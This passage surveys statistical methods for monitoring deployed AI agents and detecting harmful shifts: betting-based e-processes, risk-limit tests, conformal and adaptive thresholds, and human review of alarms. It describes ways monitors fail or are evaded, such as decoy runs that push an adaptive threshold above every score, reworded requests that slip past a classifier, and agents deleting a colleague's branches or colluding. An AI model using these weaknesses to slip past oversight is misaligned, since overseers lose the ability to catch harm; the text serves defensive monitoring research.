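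A density ratio over the full sequence might extract more evidence, but it was not tested. Some kinds of harm may also leave more durable evidence than a wrong answer does. For example, an agent can recover from a bad search, but changing its approach won't bring back deleted files.

### Learning rules to bet on

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn then Bet*, choose the signal and the bet together. Their monitor is a short list of readable rules about events such as tool errors, repeated actions and edits. At each step it fires if any rule applies. The e-process then bets that the monitor fires on more than a share p of steps. Each step multiplies the evidence by

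exp(λ) / (1 − p + p × exp(λ)) if the monitor fires, and 1 / (1 − p + p × exp(λ)) if it doesn't,

where λ sets the size of the bet.

A search program finds the rules by trying many combinations and looking for the widest gap between successful and failed runs. Chen and colleagues tested the method with a small coding agent on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 software repair tasks. From step 50 on, the share of steps so far on which the chosen rules had fired stayed at or below 68% in 31 of the 34 successful training runs. In 59 of the 146 failed runs, it never fell below 88%.

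Chen and colleagues set p halfway between these shares, at 78%. Each step on which the monitor fires raises the evidence by about 6.5%, and each step on which it doesn't fire lowers the evidence by about 23%. A run in which the monitor fires on 88% of steps takes about 190 steps to reach the threshold of 100. A single firing would be useless as an alarm because the monitor fires so often in successful runs.

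On 120 new tasks, the monitor stopped 29 of 98 failed runs and 3 of 22 successful ones, and saved 34% of the tokens. The false alarm rate was 13.6%, even though α was 1%. With only 22 successful runs, the true rate could plausibly be from 3% to 35%.

α covers only the risk from betting. The full guarantee must also allow for successful runs in which the rules fire unusually often, and for error in learning the rules. It assumes that past and future successful runs are exchangeable, as are past and future failures, and that removing one training run would rarely change the result much. Under these assumptions, the same runs can be used for both learning and calibration. But with 34 successful runs, a simplified version of the bound limits the false alarm rate only to about 36% at 95% confidence, before adding the risk from betting.

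### Testing a safety certificate

An exact 1/α threshold is possible when the null hypothesis defines a fair bet. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses this for robots and other control systems. A barrier certificate is a function B that assigns a nonnegative number to each state of a system. It is at least 1 in every unsafe state, and its expected next value is never higher than its current value. If both conditions hold, a system that starts with B = 0.05 has at most a 5% chance of ever becoming unsafe.

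Engineers can train a neural network to act as B, but it may be wrong, or the environment may change. The monitor therefore tests whether B's expected value really doesn't rise. After each step it multiplies the evidence by

1 + λ_t × (change in B),

where it chooses λ_t from 0 to 1/B before it sees the change. The upper limit keeps the evidence from becoming negative. If the certificate is valid, each factor averages at most 1, so the monitor needs no calibration runs and no estimate of a density.

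In simulations with a valid certificate and a 5% limit, the false alarm rate was at most 0.9% from any starting state. Cao and colleagues then tested a robot arm with deliberate faults, such as rotated motion commands. Without the monitor, the arm left its safe workspace in 83 of 180 runs. When the monitor's alarms stopped the arm, it left in only 19. This used a threshold that starts low and rises during the run, which raises the limit on false alarms from 10% to about 27%. With the ordinary 1/α threshold, the arm left the workspace in 40 runs, sometimes within 35 to 39 steps, before enough evidence had built up.

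An alarm means that the certificate has probably failed, but it doesn't predict an accident. In one simulated system whose certificate became invalid, nearly half of the runs raised an alarm, but none became unsafe. Using this method for a coding agent would also require a number that measures how close the agent is to causing harm, and this number shouldn't rise on average during safe work. Files and permissions don't offer a natural starting point for such a measure, as a robot's position does.

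### Failed tasks and misconduct

E-valuator and Learn then Bet were trained to recognize failed tasks. They would count a run as a success if the agent fixed a bug but deleted a colleague's branches along the way. That run could also enter the calibration set and lead the monitor to treat such behavior as normal. Flagging an agent that honestly fails at a hard problem would count as a correct detection, even though a security team would consider it a false alarm.

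Sadhuka and colleagues suggest applying their method to unsafe runs, which would mean replacing the labels. Limiting false alarms would require only harmless runs, but training the classifiers would require harmful ones too. Anthropic's 52 real cases of overeager behavior would be very little data for training a separate classifier at each step.

A few researchers do target misconduct. Schirmer and colleagues' tests on harmful text are one example. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan's *Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) constructs bets from agents' payoffs or the likelihood of their actions to detect departures from an expected strategy. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) proposes an e-process for detecting secret cooperation between agents, but leaves its implementation and large-scale testing to future work.

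### From one run to a million

All these guarantees apply to a single run, so the number of false alarms still grows with traffic. Cao and colleagues, for example, reset the evidence at the start of each run. To limit the chance of any false alarm across N runs to α, they propose limiting the chance in each run to α/N. For a million runs and an overall limit of 5%, the evidence in a single run would have to reach 20 million to raise an alarm, which is more than most short runs can accumulate.

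The online methods for controlling the false discovery rate could combine results across runs, but they need valid e-values. Cao and colleagues' e-process provides these, whereas E-valuator's estimated ratio may not be a valid e-value, however large it becomes. E-valuator's calibrated alarm does give a valid e-value, equal to 1/α if the monitor raises an alarm and 0 otherwise, where α is the false alarm limit per run. With a limit of 0.1%, that e-value is at most 1,000, but the company in the earlier example needed 10 million for its first alarm of the day.

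## Testing for rising harm instead of novelty

When a company gives its coding agents a new tool, a test of whether new runs resemble old ones will correctly show that they don't, but the operator learns only that the company has released a tool.

For agents, "the risk is still below its limit" is therefore a better null hypothesis than "the data look as before". The risk is the expected loss per run, and the operator decides what counts as a loss. New tools and tasks can't make this null hypothesis false unless they also cause more harm.

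*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2022) made this change for deployed models in general. The null hypothesis is that the average risk since deployment has never exceeded the original risk by more than a chosen tolerance. The method computes an upper confidence bound on the original risk from labeled data, and a lower confidence bound on the average risk since deployment. The monitor raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus the tolerance. If the null hypothesis is true, this can happen only when at least one bound is wrong. If the upper bound has at most a 0.5% chance of being wrong, and the lower bound has at most a 0.5% chance of ever being wrong during deployment, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%.

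In one experiment, Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a network on clean images of handwritten digits and then showed it distorted ones. All the distortions were visible, but the only one that consistently raised the error rate enough to trigger an alarm was moving the digits out of position, which looks the least harmful to a person.

They also simulated a novelty test that bets against exchangeability. It responded in much the same way to slow benign and slow harmful shifts, even though its scores depended on the model's errors. It mostly missed a harmful shift that was present from the first observation, because the data didn't change afterwards. A novelty test's evidence can also shrink after it detects a shift, as the new behavior becomes normal.

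An operator can use a test of risk to decide when to tighten a threshold or withdraw a model version, but still needs a monitor that watches each run. The test's alarm means that too many runs are causing harm. It doesn't identify the next harmful run, and the test needs outcomes that arrive after the damage. The operator can also set the loss to 1 whenever a harmless run triggers the run-level monitor, so that the test detects when that monitor's threshold has drifted.

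### Betting that the risk is too high

Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, turn the new null hypothesis into a bet. Let z_t be the loss on run t, between 0 and 1, and let ε be the limit. The null hypothesis is that the expected loss on every run, given everything seen before it, is at most ε. The bettor starts with $1, and after each run the monitor multiplies the wealth by

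1 + λ_t × (z_t − ε).

As in the test of barrier certificates, the bettor chooses λ_t in advance, here from 0 up to but not including 1/ε.

Suppose the limit is 1%, λ is fixed at 20, and the loss is 1 for a harmful run and 0 for a harmless one. A harmless run multiplies the wealth by 1 + 20 × (0 − 0.01) = 0.8, and a harmful run multiplies it by 1 + 20 × (1 − 0.01) = 20.8. If the first two runs are both harmful, the wealth reaches about $433 and passes the alarm line of $100. Any two harmful runs among the first eight are enough to raise the alarm. If exactly 1% of runs were harmful and runs were independent, this would happen only about 0.3% of the time.

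The guarantee survives any shift because of what the average factor depends on. Given the past, it equals

1 + λ_t × (expected loss − ε),

which is at most 1 whenever the expected loss is within the limit. Nothing else about the run matters. It can come from a new model version, use a tool released that morning, or depend on how users reacted to earlier runs. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the wealth ever reaches $100 is then at most 1%. The earlier bet on flagged steps failed when a new tool raised the flag rate in harmless runs. This one has no assumed flag rate to go out of date, only a limit that the operator chose.

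A monitor can respond sooner if the limit applies to the risk of each run rather than to the average risk since deployment. Suppose the limit is 1%, and the risk jumps to 5% after a million runs at 0.1%. The average stays below the limit for another 225,000 runs, and any alarm in that time would be false under the hypothesis of Podkopaev and Ramdas. Under the hypothesis of Timans and colleagues, the first run after the jump already exceeds the limit. However, a brief excess can trigger an alarm after it has ended.

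Timans and colleagues tested the method with a limit of 10% and a 10% allowance for false alarms. In one test, a classifier had to recognize unfamiliar kinds of images, whose share rose by five percentage points every 200 steps. Comparing the running average of losses with the limit caused too many false alarms. The betting test stayed within its allowance and had the shortest delays among the methods with a guarantee. Results were similar for satellite images from later years and for a ship's turbine that was wearing out.

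They ran a separate bet for each candidate threshold and discarded those whose wealth reached the alarm line. When no threshold is left, the underlying model needs an update. The false alarm limit applies to each threshold separately, so it doesn't cover an operator who keeps switching to whichever threshold remains. (Rolling risk control, which moves a threshold after each outcome, adds up the same differences between loss and limit.)

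### How a safe past delays detection

A large bet works well only for detecting a large rise in risk. With λ = 20, wealth tends to grow only if more than about 6.8% of runs are harmful. At a risk of 3%, three times the limit, it usually shrinks. With λ = 2, each harmful run multiplies wealth by only 2.98, but each harmless run reduces it by only 2%. Starting from $1, this bet typically detects a risk of 3% after about 350 runs.

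Losses during a safe period also have to be won back. If every run so far has been harmless, this many harmful runs in a row are needed to reach $100:

| Harmless runs so far | λ = 20 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 5 |
| 100 | 9 | 7 |
| 1,000 | 76 | 23 |
| 10,000 | 737 | 190 |

After 1,000 harmless runs, the smaller bet would take about 1,900 further runs, instead of 350, to detect a risk of 3%. Timans and colleagues show that the worst-case delay grows in proportion to the length of the safe period. A fixed bet would therefore soon be useless at a million runs a day.

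Timans and colleagues therefore let the bet depend on past losses. If m is their average and v their variance, the bet is

λ = (m − ε) / (v + (m − ε)²),

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1/(2ε). While the average loss is below the limit, the bettor stakes nothing and keeps the wealth intact. But after 1,000 harmless runs, it takes 11 harmful ones to lift the average above 1% and restart the betting.

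Calculating m and v from only the last 50 runs shortens this wait, since one harmful run in 50 is already 2%. The guarantee still holds because each bet depends only on past runs. Dropping old losses from the wealth itself, however, amounts to starting a new bet, and every new bet adds another chance of a false alarm. Methods called e-detectors start new bets continually, so they limit how often false alarms occur rather than the chance of ever having one.

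### Adjusting for a new mix of tasks

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that falls between testing for novelty and testing for harm. It adapts to mild changes in a model's inputs and raises an alarm when adapting fails. The method builds on conformal test martingales, which compute a conformal p-value for each new observation and bet against the hypothesis that these p-values are uniform and independent. WATCH modifies the p-values by giving more weight to calibration cases that have become more common.

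Suppose a calibration set has 80 coding runs and 20 browser runs, and browser work then grows to 40% of the total. Each coding run should now get a weight of 0.6/0.8 = 0.75, and each browser run a weight of 0.4/0.2 = 2. If one coding run and four browser runs scored higher than a new run, the weights raise the new run's p-value from 5% to roughly (1 × 0.75 + 4 × 2)/100 = 8.75%, so a run that looked unusual may be ordinary for the new mix.

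In practice nobody knows the weights, so WATCH trains a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones and derives the weights from the classifier's output. It uses a second martingale, computed from the inputs alone, to determine when to start this adjustment. The second martingale also helps explain alarms. If both martingales grow, the inputs have probably changed too much for reweighting to correct. If only the main one grows, the relation between inputs and outcomes has probably changed.

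The false alarm guarantee requires three things:

- The chance of each outcome, given the input, stays the same.
- The estimated weights are correct.
- Each new observation may depend on which earlier observations occurred, but not on their order.

Prinster and colleagues left the last condition out of the first four versions of their paper. They found the gap while using Claude Opus 5 to review the theory, and the corrected version includes a counterexample with three observations. The omission doesn't affect their experiments, because the hypothesis they test already implies the condition. Agents could easily violate this condition, for example if users change their requests in response to the latest refusal.

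The researchers used data from a medical spending survey to simulate a benign shift in which the model's prediction intervals became more reliable. The ordinary martingale raised an alarm anyway, and WATCH did not. On brightened images, WATCH raised no alarm at mild or moderate levels of distortion but did at the most severe. When the relation between inputs and outcomes changed in the medical data, WATCH detected the change after 116 observations on average, compared with 537 for the sequential test of Podkopaev and Ramdas. The ordinary martingale needed 115, so the weights in WATCH don't explain its speed. Both may be faster than the sequential test partly because it takes less evidence to show that errors have changed than to show that the average loss has risen.

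An alarm from WATCH therefore doesn't mean that the risk is above a limit. WATCH can raise an alarm when errors are unusually small as well as when they are unusually large, so a better model version could set it off. It can also fail to raise an alarm when risk rises. If 0.1% of coding runs and 2% of browser runs are harmful, increasing browser runs from 20% to 60% of the total raises the overall risk from 0.48% to 1.24%. Correct weights would account for the whole change, so WATCH would be unlikely to raise an alarm even if the operator's limit were 1%.

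Prinster and colleagues leave monitoring AI agents to future work. One difficulty is deciding what counts as the input. If it is only the user's task, a new model version will handle the same task differently and break the first condition. If it includes the agent's actions, the weights become much harder to estimate.

### Counting the labels

WATCH and the betting test both require data on how runs turned out. For agents, someone usually has to read a run to determine its outcome, and when harm is rare they have to read many runs.

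Suppose the company in the earlier example, with about 10 harmful runs per million, sets its limit at 20 per million. An attack then raises the rate to 100 per million. Even with the best possible bet, placed from the moment the attack begins, the wealth typically takes about 57,000 labeled runs to reach $100. If reviewers read 1,000 randomly chosen runs a day, that is about 57 days. If the attack instead raised the rate to 1,000 per million, the wealth would typically reach $100 after about 1,600 labeled runs, or less than two days.

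The labeled runs also have to be representative of all runs. If reviewers read only the runs that triggered an alarm, the test will not count the harm that the run-level monitor missed.

### What is impossible without labels

A monitor cannot detect some harmful shifts without labels, however much data it collects. Suppose an agent pushes code to the same repository every day, and the monitor records only the agent's commands. If an administrator makes the repository public, every later push leaks code, but the commands stay the same.

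The proof uses two possible worlds. The runs are harmless in one and many are harmful in the other, but everything the monitor can observe has the same distribution in both. The monitor therefore raises an alarm with the same probability in both worlds. If its false alarm probability in the harmless world is at most 1%, its chance of detecting the harm in the other world is also at most 1%.

Showing the monitor whether the repository is public would solve this case, but the same argument applies to anything still hidden from it, such as whether the user authorized an action. A more capable model that sees the same data has the same limitation. The only alternative to labels is an assumption that rules out the second world. For instance, if the chance of harm given the observed data never changes, an operator can reweight old labels to estimate the new risk.

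Even with labels, an operator can't guarantee that future risk will stay within the limit. If the distribution of runs never changed, the operator could reverse the bet and test the hypothesis that the risk is above 1%. After 459 harmless runs in a row, the evidence would reach 100, and the operator could permanently certify the risk as within the limit, with 99% confidence. Timans and colleagues point out that such a certificate requires a fixed distribution. An agent's next model version could therefore invalidate it.

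### Estimating errors without labels

*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) replaces the missing labels with a second model that predicts the first model's errors. The method uses these predictions only to separate large errors from small ones. It uses labeled data from before deployment to set one cutoff for true errors and another for predicted errors, so that most cases with a large predicted error also have a large true error. After deployment, the monitor tracks the share of cases with large predicted errors. It subtracts the share that were wrongly flagged in the labeled data, allows for sampling error, and raises an alarm if the result is too high.

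They created thousands of artificial shifts in four datasets, such as house prices and bicycle rentals, by withholding some kinds of cases from training and then bringing them back. The method detected 83% of harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. A simpler method, which used the predicted errors in the test of Podkopaev and Ramdas, detected 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false. The comparison isn't quite even, because each method was judged by its own definition of harm. About 41% of the shifts counted as harmful for the new method and only 17% for the simpler one, which raises the simpler method's share of false alarms. On US census data, which had natural shifts between states and years, the new method detected 48% of harmful shifts, and about 2% of its alarms were false.

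The false alarm guarantee depends on the assumption that wrongly flagged cases don't become more common after deployment. Amoukou and colleagues found only small violations in their data, and argue that a large one would require a shift that specifically affects the rare cases that look bad but aren't. Giving an agent a new tool can cause such a shift, because it can make many harmless runs look dangerous. The operator is then close to assuming that the monitor's false alarm rate hasn't drifted, which is what they wanted to find out.

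*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) introduces D3M, a method that uses disagreement between models. D3M trains a classifier whose last layer represents a range of plausible classifiers. For each batch of new cases, it samples many of these classifiers, measures how often each disagrees with the average prediction, and records the highest disagreement rate. It raises an alarm if that rate is above, say, 90% of the rates recorded on familiar data. Once in use, the monitor works without labels or the original training data.

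With a 10% false alarm rate per batch, D3M detected these shares of harmful shifts:

| Dataset | 10 cases per batch | 20 cases | 50 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue images from other hospitals | 89% | 93% | 99% |
| A newer set of everyday photos | 40% | 45% | 74% |
| Heart disease records from other hospitals | 38% | 25% | 69% |

The heart disease results varied widely between repetitions, with a standard deviation of up to 33 percentage points. A model that predicted deaths lost almost no accuracy on hospital records from 2018 onward, and D3M raised few false alarms on those records.

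Nguyen and colleagues prove that D3M detects harmful shifts and ignores benign ones, but only under assumptions about the shift and about how the true labels arise. Disagreement can't reveal an error that all the plausible classifiers share. In the repository example, they would all still rate the push as harmless. The false alarm rate applies to each batch separately, so an operator who checks a new batch every hour at the 10% level should expect two or three false alarms a day.

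### Correcting model labels with a few human ones

A small number of human labels can remove the need for such assumptions. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, let a model label most cases and use people to measure its bias. In the simplest version, the estimated risk is

average loss by model labels on the unreviewed cases + average of (true loss − loss by model labels) on the reviewed cases.

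Suppose a language model judges 3% of 15,000 unreviewed runs harmful. People review another 1,000 runs and find 1% harmful, while the model judges 2.6% of those same runs harmful. The estimated harm rate is 3% + (1% − 2.6%) = 1.4%.

If a new tool makes the model overestimate harm, the excess appears in both groups and cancels on average. The correction works however inaccurate the labeling model is, as long as the reviewed runs are a random sample from the same period. Zhang and colleagues use these estimates in Podkopaev and Ramdas's test and keep its false alarm guarantee. They also adjust how much the estimate relies on the model, based on how well its labels have matched the human ones so far.

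In one experiment, the monitored system was a small language model that answered questions. At each step, the monitor received one true label and 15 model-generated labels. Harder questions began to arrive at step 200, and the average risk crossed its limit at step 280. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with 530 for true labels alone. With GPT-4.1, the strongest labeling model, it raised the alarm at about step 450. In a test on images with increasing noise, the risk crossed the limit at step 600. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 760 and true labels alone at 800, while a method without true labels never raised one in the time available. These tests allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, so a stricter monitor would take longer.

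Model labels help less when harm is rare. Even with unlimited model labels, the variance of the estimate falls by a fraction roughly equal to the share of harmful runs the model flags times the share of its flags that are correct. Suppose a model flags 90% of harmful runs and 0.1% of harmless ones. If 1% of runs are harmful, about 90% of its flags are correct, and the variance falls by about 81%. If 10 runs in a million are harmful, fewer than 1% of its flags are correct, and the variance falls by less than 1%, so the company would need almost as many human labels as it would without the model.

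For harm this rare, choosing which runs people read helps more. The company could review all of the roughly 1,000 runs a day that the model flags, plus a random one in 1,000 of the rest. Each harmful run in the random sample would count 1,000 times, to represent the runs nobody reviewed. The weighted losses would still equal the true risk on average, so the betting test remains valid. Reviewers would read about 2,000 runs a day and find nine of the 10 harmful ones. If they read 2,000 random runs a day instead, they would find a harmful one about every 50 days.

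## Adjusting the threshold from reviewed alarms

Operators can use reviewers' verdicts to correct a threshold as well as to detect that it has drifted. If no set of past runs stays representative for long, an operator can raise the threshold after every false alarm and lower it slightly after every harmless run that raises no alarm. The threshold then adjusts as the agents' behavior changes, without anyone having to work out what changed.

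### The update rule and its bound

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, developed this method for forecasts that give a range of plausible values. The range widens after the true value falls outside it and narrows after the true value falls inside. Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, analyze a version that moves a threshold directly, which suits a monitor:

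new threshold = old threshold + η × (e − α).

Here e is 1 if a harmless run triggered an alarm and 0 if it didn't, α is the target false alarm rate, and η is the step size. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, the target is 1% and the step size is 0.01. A false alarm raises the threshold by 0.0099, and a harmless run without an alarm lowers it by 0.0001. It takes 99 harmless runs without an alarm to offset the increase from one false alarm, so the threshold stays level only if about one harmless run in 100 triggers an alarm.

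After T decisions, the false alarm rate differs from its target by at most (1 + η) / (ηT), which is about 100/T in this example. It therefore takes about 100,000 reviewed decisions to guarantee a rate within 0.001 of the target. The rate would then be between 0.9% and 1.1% for a 1% target, but could be anywhere from zero to 0.2% for a 0.1% target.

The proof takes three steps:

1. Add up all the changes. The final threshold minus the starting one equals η × (number of false alarms − αT).
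2. If the threshold is ever above the highest possible score, no run can trigger an alarm, so the next change is downward. If it is below the lowest possible score, every run triggers an alarm and the next change is upward. The threshold can therefore never leave the range from 0 to 1 by more than one step.
3. The total in step 1 is then at most 1 + η in either direction. Dividing by ηT gives the bound.

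The proof makes no assumption about where the runs come from, so the bound holds even if a new model version arrives every hour or an attacker chooses each run after seeing the current threshold.

Gibbs and Candès tested their adaptive method on forecasts of how much stock prices would swing, using ranges meant to be wrong 10% of the time. They show results for four of 12 stocks, chosen because a method without adjustment clearly failed on them. Over two-year windows, the adaptive method's error rate differed from 10% by about as much as expected from random variation alone. Without adjustment, the ranges for the mortgage company Fannie Mae were wrong far too often during the 2008 financial crisis.

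*Achieving Risk Control in Online Learning Settings* (Feldman, Ringel and colleagues, 2022) extended the rule to other kinds of error. Its method, rolling risk control, replaces e with any bounded loss, such as the share of a run's steps that the monitor blocks by mistake. The gap between the average loss and its target again shrinks in proportion to 1/T. In one test, a model estimated the distance to each point in a road video, with ranges meant to miss the true distance for 20% of the points. Over 2,000 frames, they missed it for 20.00%.

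The method requires that the strictest setting always push the loss below the target and the loosest always push it above. The share of alarms that are false doesn't meet this condition. On a day without harm, every alarm is false, so the threshold would rise until the alarms stopped, and then there would be no verdicts to lower it.

### What a long-run average leaves open

*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls this a weaker guarantee than the one for exchangeable data, because it holds only on average over the stream. The bound covers any unbroken stretch of decisions, but it can be very loose over short ones. A team with 1,000 runs a day and a 1% target could have up to 111 false alarms in one day instead of the intended 10.

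A monitor can even meet the bound without using its scores sensibly. If the step size is 2, a single false alarm raises the threshold by 1.98, above every possible score. The monitor then raises no alarms for about 50 runs or more, whatever the agents do. This monitor's bound is 1.5/T, far tighter than 100/T, even though it alternates between raising alarms on ordinary runs and raising none at all. Gibbs and Candès warn that large steps can cause this kind of oscillation, but they suggest larger steps where behavior changes faster, because small ones make the threshold slow to adapt.

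The threshold keeps moving even when nothing changes, and Gui and colleagues show that this has a drawback. Over 100 million harmless runs, a perfect fixed threshold with a false alarm rate of exactly 1% would be expected to raise one million false alarms, but chance alone would typically put the count about 1,000 above or below that. The update rule allows a difference of only about 100, so it has to move the threshold away from its ideal value to offset chance variation.

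They prove that some of this loss in accuracy is unavoidable if the gap has to shrink faster than 1/√T. If 1/√T is fast enough, an operator can use an ordinary calibrated threshold and override it only when the count is about to break the limit. When the data don't shift, this matches the accuracy of ordinary calibration, up to a constant factor. But the guarantee tightens more slowly, and it takes a million decisions to ensure that the gap is at most 0.001.

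As with a fixed threshold, the average can hide differences between task types. A separate threshold for each type would fix this, but each would need its own 100,000 decisions, or two million for 20 types.

### What reviewed alarms reveal

Reviewers need to read only the alarms, even though the rule, applied literally, requires a verdict on every run. A run that triggered no alarm can't be a false alarm, whether or not it was harmful. The operator raises the threshold after each false alarm, lowers it after each run without an alarm, and leaves it unchanged after each true alarm. This procedure controls a rate that differs from the false alarm rate only because it counts missed harmful runs as harmless. At the company in the earlier example, at most 10 runs in a million are missed harmful runs.

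Reviewers can't tell from the alarms how many harmful runs the monitor misses. In the earlier bell-curve example, harmful runs score three standard deviations higher than harmless ones, and a false alarm rate of 0.1% gives a power of 46%. If a new tool raises all harmless scores by one standard deviation, the rule raises the threshold by the same amount to keep false alarms at 0.1%. If harmful runs score the same as before, power falls to 14%, but reviewers still see the usual number of false alarms.

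Learning from alarms alone can also weaken a monitor gradually. *Nautilus Compass* (Wang, 2026) describes a monitor for coding agents that compares each request with written examples of good and bad habits. When users mark an alarm as false, the bad-habit example that triggered it loses 30% of its weight. When they mark it as true, the example gains 10%. An example therefore loses weight over time unless nearly four in five of its alarms are marked true. As its weight falls, it triggers fewer alarms, so users have fewer chances to restore it. As a safeguard, Wang accepts an update only if it improves accuracy on a fixed test set.

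### Random audits and a limit on misses

To estimate misses, reviewers also have to audit a random sample of the runs that triggered no alarm and give each miss they find extra weight to account for the runs they didn't audit.

*Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* (Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak, 2024) uses audits to set a threshold for detecting unfamiliar images. Its "false positive" is an unfamiliar image that passes as normal, which for a monitor would be a miss. People label every flagged image and a random 20% of the others. The method estimates the miss rate at each possible threshold and adds a margin for sampling error that is valid at all times. It then picks the threshold that flags the fewest images while keeping the estimate plus the margin within 5%.

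With this approach, the new tool would create more work for reviewers instead of raising the miss rate. The miss rate depends only on the scores of the cases the monitor should catch, so a change in normal behavior can't raise it. In the bell-curve example, the threshold would stay where it was and power would remain at 46%, but reviewers would get about 18 times as many false alarms.

The method starts by sending every image to a person and stops only when it has seen enough unfamiliar ones. In simulations, this took longer the rarer they were:

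| Share of unfamiliar cases | Cases people labeled before the first usable threshold |
|---|---|
| 20% | 1,770 |
| 10% | 3,549 |
| 5% | 7,054 |
| 2.5% | 14,167 |

Each row works out to about 354 unfamiliar cases. If 10 runs in a million were harmful, people would have to read about 35 million runs before the monitor could let any through on its own.

Vishwakarma and colleagues prove that the miss rate stays within its limit only if the unfamiliar cases keep coming from one distribution. When they switched to a different kind of case halfway through an experiment, the miss rate exceeded 5% until enough new cases had replaced the old ones in the estimate. Using only recent cases shortened this period, but having fewer cases widened the margin for error and led to more flagged images.

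*ASAT* (Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak, 2025) also retrains the score on the cases that people label. With one starting score, retraining let over 40% more normal images pass without review at the same limit on misses. But a score trained on earlier cases can be worse at recognizing new ones. In one experiment, the miss rate rose further after a shift than it did with a fixed score, though it soon came back under the limit. The paper's guarantee also requires a fixed distribution and covers a more cautious version of the method than the one tested.

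Skalse, Pona and colleagues (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback*, go further and learn only from random audits. For each case, their system either asks a person for the label or answers with a set of labels that should include the correct one, and never learns whether it did. They tested it on sorting requests to a language model into safe ones and 13 kinds of risk. Some users had reworded harmful requests to avoid detection, which cut the underlying classifier's accuracy from 79% to 59%. With labels for about 5% of requests, the system's answers were only somewhat less precise than those of adaptive conformal inference with every label.

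The guarantee is much looser than the one for full feedback. Over a million cases with 32 possible thresholds, the system would request feedback about 10,000 times, and the share of cases it answers correctly could still be 4.7 percentage points below the chosen level. The guarantee also assumes that nobody chooses later cases in response to the system's earlier decisions, but users do this when they reword a refused request.

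Audits find few missed harmful runs when harm is rare. If the company's monitor misses one harmful run a day and reviewers audit one unflagged run in 1,000, they will find a miss about once every 1,000 days. If they find none in a month, they can be 95% confident only that the monitor misses fewer than about 100 harmful runs a day.

### Late and mistaken verdicts

The bound assumes that each verdict arrives before the next decision. El Halabi and Brandt (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, study verdicts that arrive τ decisions late. They divide the stream into τ interleaved sequences, each with its own setting, so each verdict arrives before the next decision in its sequence. The bound then becomes roughly τ times larger. At a million runs a day, a one-hour delay is about 42,000 decisions. With that delay and a step size of 0.01, the bound would guarantee coming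 within 0.001 of the target only after more than 11 years.

An operator could instead keep a single threshold and update it whenever verdicts arrive, but the threshold might overshoot. Suppose a new tool causes 2,000 false alarms in an hour when the 1% target allows about 420. Once the verdicts arrive, the update raises the threshold by 0.01 × (2,000 − 420), or about 16. Scores never exceed 1, and each run without an alarm lowers the threshold by only 0.0001, so the monitor raises no alarms for more than three hours.

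El Halabi and Brandt suggest comparing the delay with how long past errors remain informative. In their simulations, the ratio of the two predicted performance well when each error resembled the one before, and less well for other patterns. If a company replaces its model every week and reviews take two weeks, every verdict concerns a model that is no longer running. Keeping track of all the undecided cases may also take too many resources. *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control* (2026) therefore makes choosing which cases to follow, and for how long, part of the method.

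Mistaken verdicts can cause an error that persists however many alarms are reviewed. In *Exploring the Noise Robustness of Online Conformal Prediction*, Xi, Liu and colleagues (2025) replaced 15% of the labels in an image recognition task with random ones. They tested a method that lists possible labels for each image and should include the right one 90% of the time. It missed this target by 8.4 percentage points and listed 171 labels on average. A correction reduced the gap to 0.2 points and the list to 13 labels, but it requires knowing how often labels are wrong and assumes that the errors are random.

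*Online Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Feedback* (Wang, Zecchin and Simeone, 2026) allows any pattern of mistakes in the verdicts. Its bound grows with the number of wrong verdicts, and especially with the imbalance between the two kinds of mistake. One of its remedies ignores impossible feedback, such as a report of a false alarm when the threshold was above every possible score. This keeps the threshold from drifting far out of range, but it can't correct plausible mistakes.

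Dismissing real harm is a worse reviewing mistake than accepting a false alarm as real. If reviewers accept 10% of false alarms as real, the false alarm rate settles at 1.1% instead of 1%, which is harmless. But each time they dismiss real harm, the threshold rises, and 21 such dismissals in quick succession would lift it from 0.8 to above every possible score.

Reviewers' mistakes can outnumber real misses in an audit. Suppose reviewers audit 1,000 unflagged runs a day, one in a million of those runs is harmful, and reviewers wrongly judge one harmless run in 1,000 to be harmful. They would report about one false miss a day but find a real one only about every 1,000 days. A rule that lowered the threshold after each reported miss would respond almost entirely to reviewers' mistakes.

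### When the threshold adapts to harm

An operator without enough reviewers might apply the same rule to the raw alarm rate, counting every alarm as an error. This keeps the number of alarms steady through any benign shift, but also when harm increases.

Suppose the company aims for alarms on 0.1% of runs, or 1,000 a day, and an attack makes 1% of runs harmful. In the bell-curve example, the old threshold would catch about 4,600 of the 10,000 harmful runs a day. But the rule raises the threshold until there are 1,000 alarms a day again, which leaves the monitor catching only about 10% of harmful runs. With a step size of 0.01 standard deviations, most of this change happens in about three hours. Afterward the alarm count looks normal, although nearly every alarm is now true. If reviewers had checked the alarms, the true ones would not have raised the threshold, and the monitor would have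 kept catching about 4,600 harmful runs a day.

Some danger remains even with review, because an attacker can raise the threshold by sending decoys, which are harmless runs that trigger alarms. Starting from a threshold of 0.8, 21 decoys in quick succession would raise it as much as 21 mistaken dismissals, even if reviewers judged each one correctly. A team with 1,000 runs a day would then need about two days without false alarms to bring the threshold back down, although the bound on false alarms would hold throughout.

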